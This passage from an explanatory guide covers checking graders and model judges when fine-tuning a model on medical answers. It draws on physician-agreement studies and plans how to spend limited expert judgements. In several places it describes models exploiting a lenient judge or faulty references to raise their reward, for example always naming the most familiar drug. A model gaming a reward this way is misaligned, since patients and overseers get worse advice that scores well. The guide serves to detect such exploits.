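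A shared zero is stronger evidence of a faulty reference when the models rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose 3% of the references are wrong and both models score zero on all of those questions. Each model also scores zero on 10% of the other questions through its own mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, they coincide on about 1% of questions, and roughly three-quarters of the shared zeros come from faulty references. If half of the mistakes coincide, the figure drops to 38%. OpenAI's two models probably share some mistakes because they came from the same company. Shared zeros are a good place for an expert to start, but they don't prove that the references are wrong, and they miss any faulty reference that the models agree with.

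A faulty reference can look like an exploit. Suppose the references recommend a drug that doctors no longer use for a condition. The model learns to recommend it, and the reward rises as the advice gets worse. In another job, the references are correct but the judge accepts any drug from the right family, so the model always names the most familiar one. In both jobs, the engineer sees short, fluent answers with high scores, but the first job needs new references and the second needs a stricter judge.

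A lay reader can narrow down the possibilities by comparing each answer with its reference.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the reference | The answer is right, or the model has learned a faulty reference | The grader has made a mistake |
| Answer differs from the reference | The answer is an acceptable equivalent, or an exploit | The model is wrong, the grader is too harsh, or the reference is faulty |

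Answers that match the reference and score highly are the hardest to question because nothing about them looks wrong. A faulty reference is easiest to catch before training, when an expert can answer a sample of the questions without seeing the references. Having two experts answer the same questions can also reveal problems with the task. If two careful people often disagree on the answer, OpenAI advises customers to rewrite the prompt, add context or split up the task.

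### Using o3 as the expert

OpenAI's guide says that "domain expert review is essential", but OpenAI used o3 for this review in its example. It asked o3 whether the grader gave better answers higher scores, then revised the grader until it and o3 agreed, so their agreement is weak evidence that the grader is right.

o3 also did no better on the questions than the models it was helping to assess. Under the revised grader, it averaged 0.68 on the test questions, about the same as o4-mini before training and slightly below the fine-tuned model. These scores depend on the same unchecked references, so they are only a rough guide to medical knowledge. Comparing an answer with a reference is also easier than producing one, and o3 may have been a useful checker for the more obvious faults. But if o3 and the judge, GPT-4.1, shared a false belief about a drug, no amount of revision would have revealed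 it.

A customer can test a stand-in against real experts before relying on it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers drew three questions at random for each of 53 conditions, 159 in all. Three chief physicians who had not helped write the marking criteria independently judged a model's answers, and a model judge assessed the same answers. To score the physicians by the same measure, the researchers compared each one with the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two.

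The judge passed if its agreement score was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition gets easier to meet as the test gets smaller, because smaller samples give wider intervals. A customer with only 20 expert judgements should therefore use the first condition or set a minimum score in advance. The test should also include high-scoring outputs from late in training, since a judge that grades the starting model's answers accurately may misgrade answers that training has shaped to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

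### How often experts agree

Experts often disagree about the same output. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. For each judgement, a physician decided whether a model's reply met one written criterion. Most of the 29,511 cases had two readers, and the readers disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians passed 77% of replies overall, and two people passing replies at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%.

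Choosing different physicians would not have helped much, because differences in their leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case. Word counts and other surface features barely predicted which cases physicians would disagree on, so a customer can't use them to decide which outputs need a second expert.

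Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of a split among experts by about 2.5, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Experts should therefore get the whole prompt and any source documents, even if this makes each output slower to read.

In a similar Japanese exercise, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) had two physicians independently judge whether a commercial model's answers met a set of criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51.

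Agreement also depends on the question the experts have to answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) gave three physicians 70 real queries about drugs, each with one answer from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from a hospital's drug information centre. The physicians agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943), but far less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.486).

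| Physician's experience | Chatbot answers with an error | Hospital answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 6% |
| 4 years | 33% | 7% |
| 23 years | 56% | 17% |

Choosing between answers was easy here because the chatbot was old and did badly. The physicians also recognised its answers nearly every time, despite the attempt to hide the source. Two checkpoints of one model would be harder to tell apart. Still, the results suggest that a customer can trust one expert's ranking more than one expert's count of errors. Experts looking for errors should quote the passage they think is wrong so that a colleague can check it.

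### Lay readers and model judges

Lay readers give only a little warning of bad medical answers. In an experiment reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 people judged answers that four physicians had already rated for accuracy. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. Some of the low-accuracy answers were only doubtful, since three ratings of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group. But at these rates, if a customer showed experts only the answers that lay readers rejected, the experts would never see 87% of the low-accuracy ones.

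In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated 90 answers to patients' questions, 30 from each of three models. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the lay readers rated all three favourably. The two groups used different scales, so their ratings aren't directly comparable. For one model, lay readers tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. A team that chooses between checkpoints by lay ratings could therefore pick the worse one.

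More encouragingly, participants in *But it sounded confident* often recognised inaccurate medical advice, though they could miss errors when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk.

Model judges can prefer the same answers as lay readers. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. Ten lay people per field and a GPT-4 judge compared the same pairs. The table shows how often they preferred the same answer, where guessing would give 50%.

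| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and lay readers | 80% | 80% |

One psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues report that the judge often missed harms of this kind and favoured detail, even where experts thought it would overwhelm a client. The study used only 25 questions per field, so the exact size of the gaps between the judge and the experts is uncertain, and the judge is now an old model.

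Newer judge models do better on narrower questions. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, scored 0.698 for agreement with physicians on HealthBench's criteria, compared with 0.672 for physicians' agreement with one another. Both figures are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Deciding whether a reply meets one written criterion is easier than deciding which of two replies is better overall, because a physician has already chosen what to look for.

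A judge that matches physicians on average may still be unsafe to train against, because training can amplify errors that were rare when the customer tested the judge. Judges with similar average agreement can also differ in what they overrate. *MeditronFO* compared its Gemma grades for one model with OpenAI's published grades, and Gemma's were lower on one part of HealthBench and higher on two others.

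### Making expert time go further

The simplest way to save expert time is to have lay readers read the samples first. They can filter out answers that are padded, break the format or contradict the reference. But lay readers shouldn't decide alone what the experts see, because the answers they approve include most of the errors that only an expert can find.

Experts can also pass on some of their knowledge by writing a checklist of disqualifying errors. In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, ChatGPT recommended monitoring a newer type of blood thinner with the INR, a clotting test that isn't suitable for it. Once a pharmacologist lists this error, anyone can look for it in hundreds of outputs.

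Specific checklist items work better than a general question about accuracy. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 93.4% of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions passed a general check for factual errors. But when physicians had predicted a specific harmful error, the overview made it in one case out of five. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost, so the checklist should include warnings that an answer must not omit.

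*MedVAL* (2025) offers a starting point for a checklist. Its instructions to physicians define error categories such as fabricated claims, misleading justifications and incorrect recommendations, and limit the count to errors that affect clinical understanding, decisions or safety. They also include an "other" category, which matters because a model may later learn to make errors that the expert who wrote the checklist didn't foresee.

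A language model can draft the checklist for an expert to correct. For the Japanese benchmark, GPT-5.5 drafted criteria with cited sources. The specialists adopted its proposals for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. An expert who starts from a draft may overlook what it leaves out.

A second expert can catch some of these oversights. When pairs of physicians reviewed 1,020 of the revised criteria, at least one physician flagged a problem in 65 of them. The two gave the same rating to 93.7% of the criteria, almost exactly the share that neither had flagged. So in nearly every case where one physician saw a problem, the other either passed the criterion or rated the problem differently. One expert working alone may therefore miss many faults. But every second reading takes time that could have been used to read a new output.

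Experts, like other readers, should give their verdict before they see a model's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. The model's answers made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers.

Working out every answer independently would be even safer, but it takes much longer. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that the hospital's experts took 30 to 120 minutes to answer a drug query, so 40 outputs could take 20 to 80 hours. A customer might do this only for the outputs that matter most.

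### Allocating 40 expert judgements

Suppose a hospital trains a model to answer doctors' questions about drugs. The last validation run contains 200 outputs, one per prompt, and lay readers have read them all. Two clinical pharmacologists can give 40 judgements between them.

| Outputs for the experts | Judgements | What this choice gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from different prompts | 20 | Will often miss a rare exploit |
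| Top scorers | 8 | Misses exploits that lift bad answers to middling scores |
| Disputed answers and shared zeros | 4 | Misses errors that every other reader or judge accepts |
| Second readings of the outputs above | 8 | Adds no new outputs |
| Total | 40 | |

The disputed answers are those where the grader disagrees with a lay reader or a second model judge. For the second readings, the hospital picks eight of the 32 outputs at random and hides the first expert's verdict. If it picked only answers the first expert had rejected, it would learn about false alarms but not about missed errors.

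Eight second readings can reveal only serious disagreement. If the pharmacologists agree as often as the physicians in the Japanese study, they should disagree on about two of the eight. At that rate, they would disagree on five or more only about 3% of the time, so a result that high would suggest that the definition of an error is unclear.

If the experts find no exploit in the 20 random outputs, then at 95% confidence, the detection formula still allows for an exploit in up to 14% of the model's answers. For a model that answers 2,000 questions a month, that is up to about 280 bad answers.

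That figure assumes that the experts recognise every case. In the drug study, one physician reported errors in 23 chatbot answers and the most experienced reported them in 39, so the first found at most 59% of the answers that the other did. If experts recognise 60% of cases, an exploit could appear in up to 23% of answers, or about 460 a month, without being seen.

Using all 40 judgements on random outputs would lower these limits to 7% and 12%, but the hospital would be less likely to find exploits that raise scores sharply. In the earlier example, an exploit appears in 5% of all outputs but 25% of the top tenth. If the experts recognise it on sight, they have about a 96% chance of finding it by reading eight top scorers and 20 random outputs, compared with 87% for 40 random outputs. If the exploit is spread evenly across scores, their chance of finding it in the same 28 outputs is only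 76%.

The hospital could ask a language model to read the other 168 outputs, using the experts' checklist and verdicts as a guide. Before relying on the model, the hospital should check whether it catches the errors that the experts found. If the experts found five errors and the model caught them all, its true catch rate for such errors could still be as low as 55%, and it might do worse on other kinds. A model from a different company than the grader is less likely to miss the same errors, but the two may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.
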